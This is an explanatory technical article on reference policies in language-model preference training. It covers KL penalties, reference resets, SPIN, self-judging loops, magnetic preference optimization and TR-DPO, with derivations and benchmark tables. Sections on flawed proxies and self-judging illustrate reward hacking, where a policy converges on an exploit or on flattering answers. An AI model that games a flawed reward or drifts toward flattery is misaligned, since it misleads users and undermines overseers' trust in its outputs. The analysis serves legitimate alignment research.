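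For a version of PPO without clipping, Huang and colleagues derive a bound on the total number of gradient steps that is proportional to C_base · B³/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. B combines the size of the model's features with the size of the weights that turn them into reward. In the counterexample, C_base and B stay constant, so the bound with resets grows roughly as 1/ε³, while a fixed reference requires at least exp(1/(4√ε)) steps, up to smaller factors.

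The same framework covers methods that use least squares to fit changes in log probability to rewards, with bounds that grow as 1/ε³ or 1/ε^3.5. Clipping has a smaller role in the framework than the KL penalty. It limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large, but whether it can preserve coverage by itself is an open question. The guarantees therefore do not cover training runs that drop the KL penalty and rely on clipping.

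In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the difference appears at an ordinary level of accuracy, with a target average reward of 0.99. To make the collapse easier to see, they changed the problem so that the runner-up has a reward of 0.8, the best response starts with probability 1/16, and there are 100 bad responses. Every run uses exact gradients and the same learning rate.

| Reference | β | Steps to reach 0.99 |
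|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.042 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The run that reset every 100 steps needed about 29 rounds. Its penalty was 30 times stronger, so it would have taken 30 rounds if each had been solved exactly. With resets every 10 steps, it took 52 rounds, so those rounds must have stopped well short of their targets, but training finished more than five times sooner. The fastest setting was therefore not the one that best satisfied the theorem's condition. Huang and colleagues still recommend solving each round fairly thoroughly, and they note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round.

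### How much of the benefit comes from moving the reference

The tolerance theorem applies to any policy, but the step counts assume that the policy is softmax-linear, meaning that its features are frozen and training adjusts only the weights that turn them into logits. The reward must also be a linear function of the same features, up to a constant for each prompt. Training a real language model changes the features too, and nobody has shown that its rounds can meet the tolerance in a polynomial number of steps. The theory also treats each response as a single unit and does not cover tasks in which a model acts over many turns.

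The lower bound compares resets only with a fixed reference and a constant β. Developers could instead keep the original reference and use a coefficient of β/t in round t, which gives the same sequence of targets as resets. Huang and colleagues' gradient formula for the softmax-linear model suggests that this would work equally well. If earlier rounds were exact, the gradient in round t would point in the same direction as with resets and be t times smaller, so a learning rate t times larger would produce identical updates. The fixed reference would even have an advantage, because errors from earlier rounds would not affect each new target. In this simple model, then, changing the targets gradually prevents the collapse, and moving the reference is only one way to do that.

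Developers can also avoid the collapse by continuing to sample from the base model. In the counterexample, the base model produces the best response once in six attempts on average, and fine-tuning on its highest-reward samples has its own coverage-based guarantee. Huang and colleagues set these methods aside because they want to explain algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which train on the current policy's samples.

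For hard tasks, the best response may be so rare that a guarantee based on C_base is useless. An extension of the theorem compares the trained policy with any chosen policy instead of the best possible one, and its guarantee depends on how well the base model covers the chosen policy. For the policy that Best-of-N sampling produces, this coverage coefficient is at most N. Training with resets can therefore aim to match the best of 100 samples, even when the best possible response appears only once in a billion.

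### Preserving coverage is different from preserving human likeness

Coverage is defined only in terms of the policy and the reward, so "coverage-preserving" training need not keep the model close to its original behavior. For example, an automatic checker might grade only the final answer to a mathematics prompt. A model that writes clear solutions and is right 10% of the time has a coverage cost of 10 on that prompt. A model that is always right has a coverage cost of 1, the best possible value, even if it writes its working in a mixture of languages that no reader can follow.

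The half-as-often guarantee has the same limit, because it applies only to the combined probability of the top-reward responses. If the reward ignores or slightly disfavors hedges, warnings or the model's usual tone, the model can lose them even while its coverage improves. Exact rounds keep the original odds between a clear solution and a garbled one if both earn full marks, but even a small bonus for brevity would eventually make the garbled one more likely if it were shorter.

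Good coverage does not imply variety either. If a prompt has twenty correct solutions, a policy that always gives the same one still has a coverage cost of 1. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how this narrowing arises when answers are checked automatically, because updates from finite batches favor the solutions that happened to be sampled and suppress valid alternatives. Huang and colleagues use exact gradients in their counterexample to exclude this effect, so a real run could have both problems.

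Coverage and resemblance to human text can diverge even before preference training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that cross-entropy, the usual measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text, can be a poor predictor of its performance on later tasks. They propose coverage of high-quality responses as the better guide to what post-training can achieve. Developers who want to know how far a model has moved from human writing still need a separate measurement, such as the cumulative divergence.

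### If the reward is a flawed proxy

None of the proofs assumes that the reward measures quality well. If developers train on a proxy, the "best responses" are the ones with the highest proxy reward, and the theorem guarantees that training converges efficiently to those.

To see the danger in the simulated problem, suppose the runner-up, with a reward of 0.8, is an honest answer, and the response with a reward of 1 exploits a flaw in the reward model. Coverage collapse then does some good, because it keeps the fixed-reference run giving mostly honest answers for thousands of steps. Resetting every 10 steps brings the policy to the exploit about 14 times sooner. With the stronger penalty, β = 1.28, a fixed reference would hold the exploit's probability at about 10% however long training continued, but resets at the same β remove that limit.

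This is why much of the work on reward hacking aims to limit distance from the original model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressively optimizing an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality once the policy has moved far enough, and it lists limiting drift from a trusted reference as a central safeguard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that developers commonly use fixed references for this purpose, but their theory does not model reward hacking.

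*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that penalizing divergence from a reference policy can give better true performance than optimizing a faulty proxy reward alone, but that a weak reference then limits how good the policy can become. Whether to keep the reference fixed therefore depends on whether the reference or the reward is more trustworthy, which can change during training.

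*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) approaches the problem by correcting the proxy. It bounds the loss in true reward for any method that produces the initial model reweighted exponentially by a reward, including exact rounds with resets. The bound has its own coverage factor for the data used to correct the proxy. These data need to cover the policies between the one the proxy favors and the one the true reward favors. Each reset strengthens the reweighting and can take the policy into regions where old corrections provide little information about its responses.

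Resets do not always make a flawed proxy more harmful. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a run with resets had a proxy reward after 1,200 steps roughly in the range of runs without them, as the β/k equivalence predicts, but its true reward was significantly higher. Coverage theory cannot explain this difference because it has only one reward and so cannot predict how two policies with similar proxy scores will differ in true quality.

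## Self-play and games in which the reference follows the player

In self-play, a language model trains against an earlier copy of itself. That copy usually also serves as the reference policy, so the reference changes every round by design. Human judgment can still enter through example responses or a model of people's preferences, and this choice largely determines the final policy.

### SPIN and its fixed target

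Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN. It starts from an SFT model and the dataset of example responses behind it. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy π_t answers prompts from the dataset.
2. The developers pair each dataset response, as the preferred one, with the model's own response to the same prompt, as the rejected one.
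3. They train π_{t+1} on these pairs with a DPO-style loss, using π_t as the reference.

The loss for a dataset response y and a model response y′ is ln(1 + exp(−[s(y) − s(y′)])), where s(y) = β · ln[π(y)/π_t(y)]. To see where this leads, take any two responses a and b. Training sees a preferred to b with a frequency proportional to π_data(a) · π_t(b), and the reverse with a frequency proportional to π_data(b) · π_t(a). The average loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies, so s(y) must equal ln[π_data(y)/π_t(y)] plus a constant. Solving for the new policy gives

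π_{t+1} ∝ π_t · (π_data/π_t)^(1/β)

This SPIN update is the same as an exact round with a reference reset in which the reward is ln(π_data/π_t). The reward is positive for responses that the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often. Once the model matches the data, the reward is zero everywhere and the policy stops changing. A reward that stayed fixed across rounds would reweight responses in the same way after every reset, but SPIN's reweighting gets weaker as the model approaches the data distribution.

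The data distribution is always a fixed point, but exact updates do not always converge to it. Each round multiplies the gap between the model's log odds and the data's by 1 − 1/β. Suppose the data contain response A 80% of the time and the model starts at 50%. With β = 2, the gap halves each round, and A's probability rises to 67%, then 74%, then 77%. With β = 1, the model reaches 80% in one round. Below β = 0.5, each round overshoots the data's log odds by more than the last, in alternating directions. At β = 0.1, the first exact round would raise the odds of A from even to about a million to one, and the second would overshoot even further the other way.

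Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 for their first three rounds. They made two passes over the data with a small learning rate, so their training presumably stopped far short of such extreme policies. They recommend a larger β near the end for stability, and raised it to 5 in the fourth round. At that value, the exact update would close a fifth of the gap.

The experiments started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on the UltraChat dataset, and used 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (43.73 to 54.90), and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (26.76 to 38.97). MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a point. Another pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset lowered the average to 57.23, while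 DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 raised it to 61.31.

The shrinking gains are consistent with a process approaching its target, but Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth after the second round, which would shrink the gains anyway. Training longer within the first round never matched the second round's score, so something in the new round helped. It could have been the fresh responses or the new reference, since both changed together.

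SPIN is tied to human data through its preferred responses, and resetting the reference does not weaken that tie. Chen and colleagues describe the responses in these experiments as human-annotated, but OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat dialogues they came from, so the process was converging toward another model's writing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dataset limits how good the model can become.

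### When the model is its own judge

Self-Rewarding Language Models, a framework from Yuan and colleagues (2024), has no such target. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model itself provides the preference feedback for iterative DPO. If developers also reset the reference each round, the responses, the judgments and the reference all come from the same model. People then influence later rounds only through the prompts, the initial weights and any earlier training in how to judge.

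In a simplified case, the model scores responses with the reward implied by its own probabilities, β · ln(π_t/π_0). The result of the next round then depends heavily on the reference. If developers keep the original reference π_0, the optimum is π_0 · exp(ln[π_t/π_0]), which equals π_t. The policy does not change because the judge's scores add no new information.

Resetting the reference to π_t instead makes the optimum proportional to π_t · (π_t/π_0), which doubles every change in log odds since the start. If the odds of a flattering answer over a plain one have tripled so far, the resets alone will raise them to 9 times the original after the next round, then 81 times, then 6,561 times.

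In practice, judging can be better or worse than in this case. A model that reads and grades an answer may notice mistakes it made when writing, which gives the next round real information. But if the training data record only which answer won, a slight preference counts as much as a strong one, and the policy can drift even with a fixed reference. A persistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, can also affect the labels in every round. SPIN's dataset would counteract this bias once the model's answers became longer than the examples, but a self-judging loop has no comparable correction.

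### Instability over repeated rounds

SPIN has been less stable when other researchers have run it. Yibo Wang of Nanjing University and colleagues reran it for five rounds alongside their own alternatives in two papers, *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called T-SPIN. The table gives average scores on the ten benchmark tasks used in each paper. The two sets of tasks partly differ, so only columns with the same starting score are comparable.

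| Round | SPIN, original (Zephyr) | SPIN, rerun (Zephyr) | T-SPIN (Zephyr) | SPIN, rerun (Mistral) | SPACE (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 38.56 | 38.56 | 48.42 | 48.42 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 48.51 | 50.18 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 47.82 | 51.48 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 49.33 | 51.83 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 48.61 | 52.03 |
| 5 | – | 40.62 | 43.47 | 48.57 | 52.43 |

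Both reruns of SPIN peaked in round 3. On Zephyr, the ten-task average hides most of the decline that followed because it includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The IFEval score rose from 2.76 to 22.88 over the five rounds. The average of the other nine tasks rose from 42.5 to 44.1 by the end of round 3, then fell to 42.6 by the end of round 5, losing almost the entire gain.

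Both papers trace the instability to SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. If the model's response is identical to the dataset's, the gap is zero for any policy, so the pair provides no training signal. This explains why the signal weakens in later rounds, but it does not show that SPIN is unstable at its target, where the model's distribution matches the dataset's. Most pairs there still contain different responses, and the exact logistic update leaves the policy unchanged. The instability more likely comes from finite samples and incomplete optimization, perhaps made worse by a small β.

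Implementation details may also matter. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that SPIN's published code draws rejected responses equally from the two most recent policies, even though the reference is only the latest one. They tested this choice on Gemma-2B, in a variant of SPIN with a modified reference. The average scores for the three rounds were 46.65, 47.19 and 47.60 with two policies, and 46.63, 46.57 and 46.69 with only the latest.

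The base model was the only policy available in the first round, so both conditions were the same, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. Noise is therefore considerable, but by the third round the difference had grown to 3.1 points. The Zephyr rerun in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* used 50,000 model responses per round, while the original also carried over the previous round's responses, for a total of 100,000. The rerun may have lacked a feature that helps keep SPIN stable.

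Alami and colleagues, like He and colleagues, use a geometric mixture of the latest policy and the base model as the reference, here proportional to π_t^(1−w) · π_0^w. They report results for w = 0.05. If each round is solved exactly and the rounds converge, the end point is a blend of π_data and π_0 rather than π_data alone. The base model's weight in this blend is wβ/(1 + wβ), which for w = 0.05 is about 5% at β = 1 and 0.5% at β = 0.1.

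In the experiments, values of w above 0.2 kept the policy so close to the base model that scores hardly improved. The formula predicts a weaker effect at a small β, which is another sign that real rounds stop well short of their optima. The evidence that the mixture helps is also limited. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, it seemed to outperform plain SPIN mainly in the humanities and science categories.

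T-SPIN uses the original model's responses as examples to move away from. Before training starts, the initial policy answers every prompt once, and these answers remain in the training data. The loss ranks the dataset response above the current model's response, and the current model's response above the initial one. The second comparison continues to provide a signal when the first fades. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* calls the initial responses an anchor, but they cannot limit cumulative divergence as a reference policy does.

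T-SPIN also has no reference policy. In SPIN, the score of a response depends on how much its probability has risen, so a response can score well and still be unlikely. In the second round of SPIN, nearly half of the training samples had higher scores but lower probabilities. T-SPIN scores each response by its log probability alone, so scores and probabilities agree.

However, removing the reference changes the fixed point. If the model already matched the data, the first comparison would use two samples from the same distribution, and its exact optimum would assign every text the same probability. The second comparison offsets this only in part, so T-SPIN depends on stopping each round early. In practice, T-SPIN worked better than SPIN, and restoring the reference reduced performance. Removing the comparison to the initial responses lowered the final average from 43.47 to 41.79.

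SPACE also keeps the latest policy as the reference, but it trains the model to classify each response separately as coming from the dataset or from the model, based on ln(π/π_t), rather than training on the gap between the two responses. The best possible classifier has ln(π/π_t) = ln(π_data/π_t), so one round solved exactly reaches the data distribution, as it would in SPIN with β = 1. SPIN's exact logistic update also stays at the data distribution once it is there, although *SPACE* presents this as an advantage over SPIN.

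Dataset responses became less likely during training under SPIN but more likely under SPACE. Under SPIN, the gap in likelihood between dataset responses and the model's own responses widened only because the likelihood of the model's own responses fell faster. Since SPACE resets its reference as often as SPIN does, this suggests that how a method optimizes each round can matter more for stability than whether it moves the reference.

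### Preference games and the magnet

Other forms of self-play replace the dataset with a model of human preferences. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent the cyclic preferences that groups of people can have, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A preference model avoids this problem by directly predicting how often people would choose one response over another.

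Training then becomes a two-player game in which each policy is rewarded when people prefer its response to the other's. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If three responses beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one-third.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that when a policy is trained by self-play with mirror descent, the standard method, it tends to circle the equilibrium instead of reaching it. Only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would require storing and running many models.

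Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues developed for games in general, adds a second penalty. Write P(y beats π_t) for the chance that people prefer y to a response from the current policy. The update is

π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes E[P(y beats π_t)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_mag) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

The penalty toward π_t limits only the size of each step. The penalty toward π_mag, the magnet, pulls the policy toward a chosen point for as long as that point stays put. The solution is

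π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−w) · [π_mag · exp(P(y beats π_t)/β)]^w, with w = ηβ/(1 + ηβ)

With a suitable step size and a fixed magnet, the policy itself converges, and its distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor each step. The solution satisfies π* ∝ π_mag · exp(P(y beats π*)/β). It is the equilibrium of a regularized game that penalizes both players for moving away from the magnet, and it generally differs from the equilibrium of the game based on preferences alone.

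### A magnet that stays at the original reference

Two methods for language models use the original reference as the magnet. Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the original reference. Such mixtures are hard to sample from, because the correct probability of each token depends on all the ways the response could continue. When Alami and colleagues trained a model to sample from one, performance got worse from the second round on.

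*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by sampling only from the current policy. In each round of the method, INPO, the current policy generates pairs of responses and a preference model or annotator picks the winner of each pair. A squared-error loss then fits the update above directly, with π_0 in place of π_mag. Zhang and colleagues penalize distance from π_t to keep training stable and distance from π_0 to help avoid reward hacking. Starting from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

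The weight w on the original reference can look small in any one round. In the schedule behind INPO's convergence proof, it falls as 2/(t + 2), so by round 98 it is only 2%. Yet the original's influence never fades. If training starts at π_0, every later policy has the form

π_t ∝ π_0 · exp(weighted average of past win rates/β)

This holds because each update averages, on a log scale, two policies that both contain π_0 with full weight. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the cumulative divergence stays within the one-round limit of 1/β nats for any number of rounds.

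Keeping the reference fixed limits what repeated rounds can add. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) studies a procedure that fully solves each round against the previous policy while penalizing divergence from the original reference. When preferences are nearly free of cycles, the first round is approximately ordinary RLHF, where a response's reward is its average preference over the reference's responses. The second round adds a correction for the cycles, and later rounds change little to a first approximation. If scores keep rising in the third or fourth round of real training, the likely reasons include incomplete optimization, strongly cyclic preferences, fresh data and a moving reference.

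### A magnet that moves

Regularized Nash dynamics removes the magnet's influence from the final result. Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that each player's payoff includes a penalty for diverging from a regularization policy, and the opponent's penalty counts in the player's favor, so the game remains zero-sum. After a period of training, the current policy becomes the new regularization policy. The solutions of these successive games converge to an equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash, an AI system that plays the board game Stratego, is built on this method.

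In Stratego, the rules determine who has won, so the payoff is exactly what the designers want to maximize, and there is no reason to preserve the initial policy's habits. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO) also updates the reference policy, which it calls the magnet, but does so for language models, where the payoff comes from a learned preference model. It replaces the magnet with the current policy at regular intervals.

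Suppose a preference model wrongly predicts that people would choose a flattering response over a plain one 60% of the time. The original reference gives the flattering response a probability of 1%, and β = 0.1. The flattering response's win rate is always 0.1 higher than the plain one's, so an equilibrium with a fixed magnet multiplies its odds by e, and its probability rises to 2.7%. A moving magnet repeats that multiplication at every stage, so the probability reaches 99.6% after ten stages, as in the earlier ten-round table.

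Wang and colleagues argue that the regularized equilibrium may not reflect true human preferences, because the reference pulls the policy away from them. Zhang and colleagues value this pull as protection against reward hacking. As with resets in general, the choice depends on whether the reference or the preference model is more reliable. When the reference follows the policy, human data can restrain the policy only through the comparisons used to train the preference model.

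As with plain resets, responses that the original model never gives stay absent, and responses that tie for best can keep their relative odds. But if the equilibrium is unique and the original model gives every response in it some probability, the end point does not depend on the original model's probabilities.

In MPO's safety experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B for three rounds on prompts from two safety datasets. A cost model not used in training rated the responses, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

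| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF | Cost on HH-Harmless | Wins against SFT model, judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| No self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

In a separate ablation, MPO also clearly outperformed a version with the reference fixed throughout. This supports moving the reference, but three rounds of resets also weaken the effective penalty to roughly a third, so a fairer comparison would have given the fixed-reference version a smaller β.

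The gains in general ability were much smaller. Four rounds on Llama-3-8B raised the average of six benchmarks from 33.16 to 33.95, while the score on MUSR, which tests multistep reasoning, fell from 42.32 to 40.87.

### Does a moving magnet converge?

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* presents theorems that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game when the magnet changes. But in September 2026, Holeček and Lisý wrote that they knew of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet, though they accept the result for regularized Nash dynamics. The two claims cannot both be right as stated. Whether the policy converges depends on what happens between magnet updates.

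Suppose training fully solves each regularized game before the magnet moves. Let π be the old magnet, π′ the solution that replaces it, and π* an equilibrium of the original game. Taking logarithms of π′ ∝ π · exp(P(y beats π′)/β) and averaging gives

KL(π* ‖ π) − KL(π* ‖ π′) = KL(π′ ‖ π) + [P(π* beats π′) − 1/2]/β

No policy beats an equilibrium more than half the time, so the last term is never negative. The other term on the right is positive whenever the magnet moves, so every move brings the policy closer to the equilibrium. The main claim in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* is therefore sound in this exact setting, and it holds for any method that solves the individual games, including magnetic mirror descent. The fast rate claimed in the paper applies within each regularized game. The paper's theorems about the moving magnet do not give the number of moves needed.

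To save memory, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues ran freezes the opponent along with the magnet and replaces both at the same time. During each stage, the policy therefore learns to beat a fixed opponent rather than one that adapts. The optimum of a stage is proportional to π · exp(P(y beats π)/β), where π is the old policy. The exact solution has the new policy in the exponent instead. Each stage is therefore a step of ordinary mirror descent, whose policies circle the equilibrium.

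Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between letting both players adapt and freezing the opponent. Suppose the starting policy plays the three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 0.2, as in MPO's safety experiments. The equilibrium of one-third each is 0.070 nats from the starting policy. If both players adapt, the first stage cuts this distance to 0.025. If the opponent stays frozen, the distance grows to 0.178 after one stage and 0.479 after two. Shorter stages would slow this growth but not reverse it.

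Freezing the opponent may matter little for language models if preferences are mostly free of cycles. When each response has a consistent quality score and win rates depend linearly on the difference in scores, a frozen opponent and an adaptive one give the same result. MPO improved steadily over its three safety rounds, with no sign of circling. But the reason for using a game is that preferences can be cyclic, and a frozen opponent can fail when they are. Holeček and Lisý's remark is too broad for the exact method, but the proof for exact stages does not extend to the version that Wang and colleagues used to train language models.

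## Benchmark comparisons of fixed, replaced and averaged references

Ordinary training doesn't solve its games or rounds exactly, so only experiments can show whether moving the reference helps a real model. In benchmark comparisons by several groups, moving the reference usually raised scores, by a fraction of a point to more than ten points, but updating it very often sometimes ruined the model.

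### Trust Region DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) introduced Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Like ordinary DPO, it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, but it updates the reference during training. They tested soft updates, which set the reference's weights to α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference, and hard updates, which replace the reference with the current policy every τ steps.

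They made the same change to two relatives of DPO. IPO uses a squared-error loss, and KTO counts losses more heavily than equal gains.

Gorbatovski and colleagues begin their case for updating the reference with a known problem in DPO. As with SPIN, training can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making both less likely. The lost probability must shift to other responses, which can include unfamiliar ones that appear in no training pair. The researchers associate this shift with overoptimization.

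They suggest that a fixed reference makes the leak hard to reverse. Let m be β times the growth in the log odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, measured from the reference. The gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), and the main term in the loss's curvature is proportional to e^m/(1 + e^m)². At the start, m is 0 and these factors are 0.5 and 0.25. By m = 4, both are about 0.02. If training has begun by lowering the probabilities of both responses, the nearly flat loss may keep it from changing course. Resetting the reference returns m to 0 and restores the curvature.

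This explains why training speeds up again after a reset, but not why it should change direction. The restored gradient still only widens the gap between the two responses, which the model can still do by making both less likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is mostly experimental.

In a toy problem, a tiny recurrent network chooses among nine possible sequences. It was fine-tuned on three of them and then trained for 200 passes on a single preference pair. Averaged over 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability onto the seven sequences outside the pair. With soft reference updates at α = 0.6 or hard updates every eight steps, the preferred sequence gained probability and the other seven lost it. IPO behaved like DPO, but KTO did not move probability onto those seven sequences even with a fixed reference.

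When DPO and TR-DPO had moved the language model Pythia 2.8B equally far from the SFT model, both the preferred and the rejected responses were more likely under TR-DPO. This suggests that TR-DPO had shifted less probability to unfamiliar text.

### Results on Pythia and Llama 3

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the first large comparison, using Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They trained the models on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the outputs with those of the fixed-reference versions on 500 test prompts.

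With α = 0.6 and τ = 512, the results were mixed. On dialogue, the 2.8-billion-parameter model with soft updates won 42.4% of comparisons against DPO and lost 32.4%. The 6.9-billion-parameter model with soft updates lost more often than it won on both tasks, and at 12 billion parameters both kinds of update lost to DPO on summaries. Across DPO, IPO and KTO, hard updates came out ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons and soft updates in 10 of 18. With 500 prompts, the difference between wins and losses has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so many of these results are within sampling error.

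The published settings also make some of the larger gains hard to explain. With a batch size of 128 and one pass over the data, the summary runs would last about 573 steps. At τ = 512, the only reset would come 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen to about 13% of its peak. Yet with hard updates, the 6.9-billion-parameter models won by 8 points for DPO, 14 for IPO and 15 for KTO. Either the published settings are incomplete or something other than the reset produced much of the difference.

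Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the soft updates as happening at every step. At α = 0.6, that would keep the reference less than one step behind the policy and almost remove the penalty. But hard updates every 64 steps, which leave the reference about 32 steps behind on average, lost to DPO on dialogue by 51.0% to 29.6%. Soft updates did much better, which would be odd if their reference were much closer to the policy, so they may have run less often than described.

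The best-known results come from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In the Base setting, the team fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat and then trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The Instruct setting started from Meta's finished chat model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use GPT-4 as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers. MixEval collects questions on knowledge, reading and reasoning.

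| Benchmark and setting | SFT | DPO | Soft update, α = 0.8 | Hard update, τ = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Base | 8.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Arena-Hard, Base | 3.2 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 |
| MixEval, Base | 64.8 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Instruct | 24.9 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Arena-Hard, Instruct | 19.1 | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 |
| MixEval, Instruct | 74.7 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

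The rise from 18.2% to 27.7% is larger than the typical gain. When training started from the Instruct model, hard updates added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing on Arena-Hard. MixEval scores hardly changed in either setting. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from earlier work whose setup they replicated, so small differences in training could contribute to the gap.

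Their sweep over τ, the number of training steps between reference resets, is better evidence because the same team trained all the models with reference updates. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in the Base setting. The number of resets for each τ is calculated from the dataset size and batch size.

| τ | Resets in the run | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
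| 256 | 1 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 20.7 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 20.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 | 25.1 | 11.8 |

For DPO and IPO, scores rise steadily up to 14 resets and then begin to fall. KTO scores highest with one reset, and with 29 it scores lower than with a fixed reference. Training became unstable with reset intervals shorter than 16 steps and with soft updates at α = 0.9. The team chose τ = 32 from a sweep on the same benchmark it reported, which probably raises the main score slightly.

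The best interval also depends on the model and data. Llama 3 gained most from resets every 32 steps, while resets every 64 steps harmed Pythia on dialogue. Some Pythia results for KTO look more like failed runs than effects of the reference. With a single reset at step 1,024, for example, the model lost 79.0% of comparisons, but with resets at steps 512 and 1,024, it won more than it lost.

### Higher quality at equal distance

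Resets weaken the effective penalty, so TR-DPO might only have the same effect as lowering β in DPO. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data at several values of β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness.

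Models trained with fixed and updated references scored similarly when they were close to the SFT model. Further away, the fixed-reference models began to deteriorate, while the updated-reference models kept improving and reached a higher peak. TR-DPO scored higher than DPO at equal distance from the SFT model and at equal diversity, as measured by the overlap among a model's outputs. TR-DPO models also generally produced shorter answers than DPO models at the same distance, except for one with soft updates and β = 0.01, which produced long outputs because it repeated words.

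These curves suggest that the path away from the SFT model matters as well as the distance. They also show that TR-DPO's best models are further from the SFT model than DPO's best models, so a developer who chooses the highest-scoring TR-DPO model accepts more cumulative divergence in return for the higher score.

Liu and colleagues found that using a more capable model as the DPO reference improved the trained model only when the two were similar, probably in architecture or pretraining data. This suggests another reason why updating the reference might help. A recent checkpoint meets both conditions, because it has had more preference training than the SFT model and is almost identical to the policy.

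A comparison by He and colleagues provides less support. Their mixed-reference method earned more reward at a lower KL divergence than fixed-reference methods on three datasets, but they measured their own method's divergence from the mixed reference. Because the current policy is part of that mixture, a low figure does not show that the model stayed near the original.

*TUR-DPO* (2026) compares a frozen reference with a moving-average reference in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The moving average raised the score from 62.4 to 62.8 on GSM8K and from 44.7 to 45.1 on a question-answering task. It also slightly improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a later experiment with a simulated human judge, TR-DPO gained little.

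### A reference that follows at a constant distance

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights as the reference. They train with GRPO on the model's own samples, with rewards based on whether the final answer is right. If θ stands for the policy's weights, each update of the reference is

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

An η of 1 gives a fixed reference, and a smaller η lets the reference follow more closely.

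In 2024, Ramé and colleagues used an average of recent weights as the anchor in a method called WARP. The method also merges separately trained policies, then moves the merged model part of the way back toward the initial model to recover features from pretraining. The next iteration starts from the resulting model. Moving back toward the initial model counteracts some of the drift, which averaging recent weights cannot do by itself.

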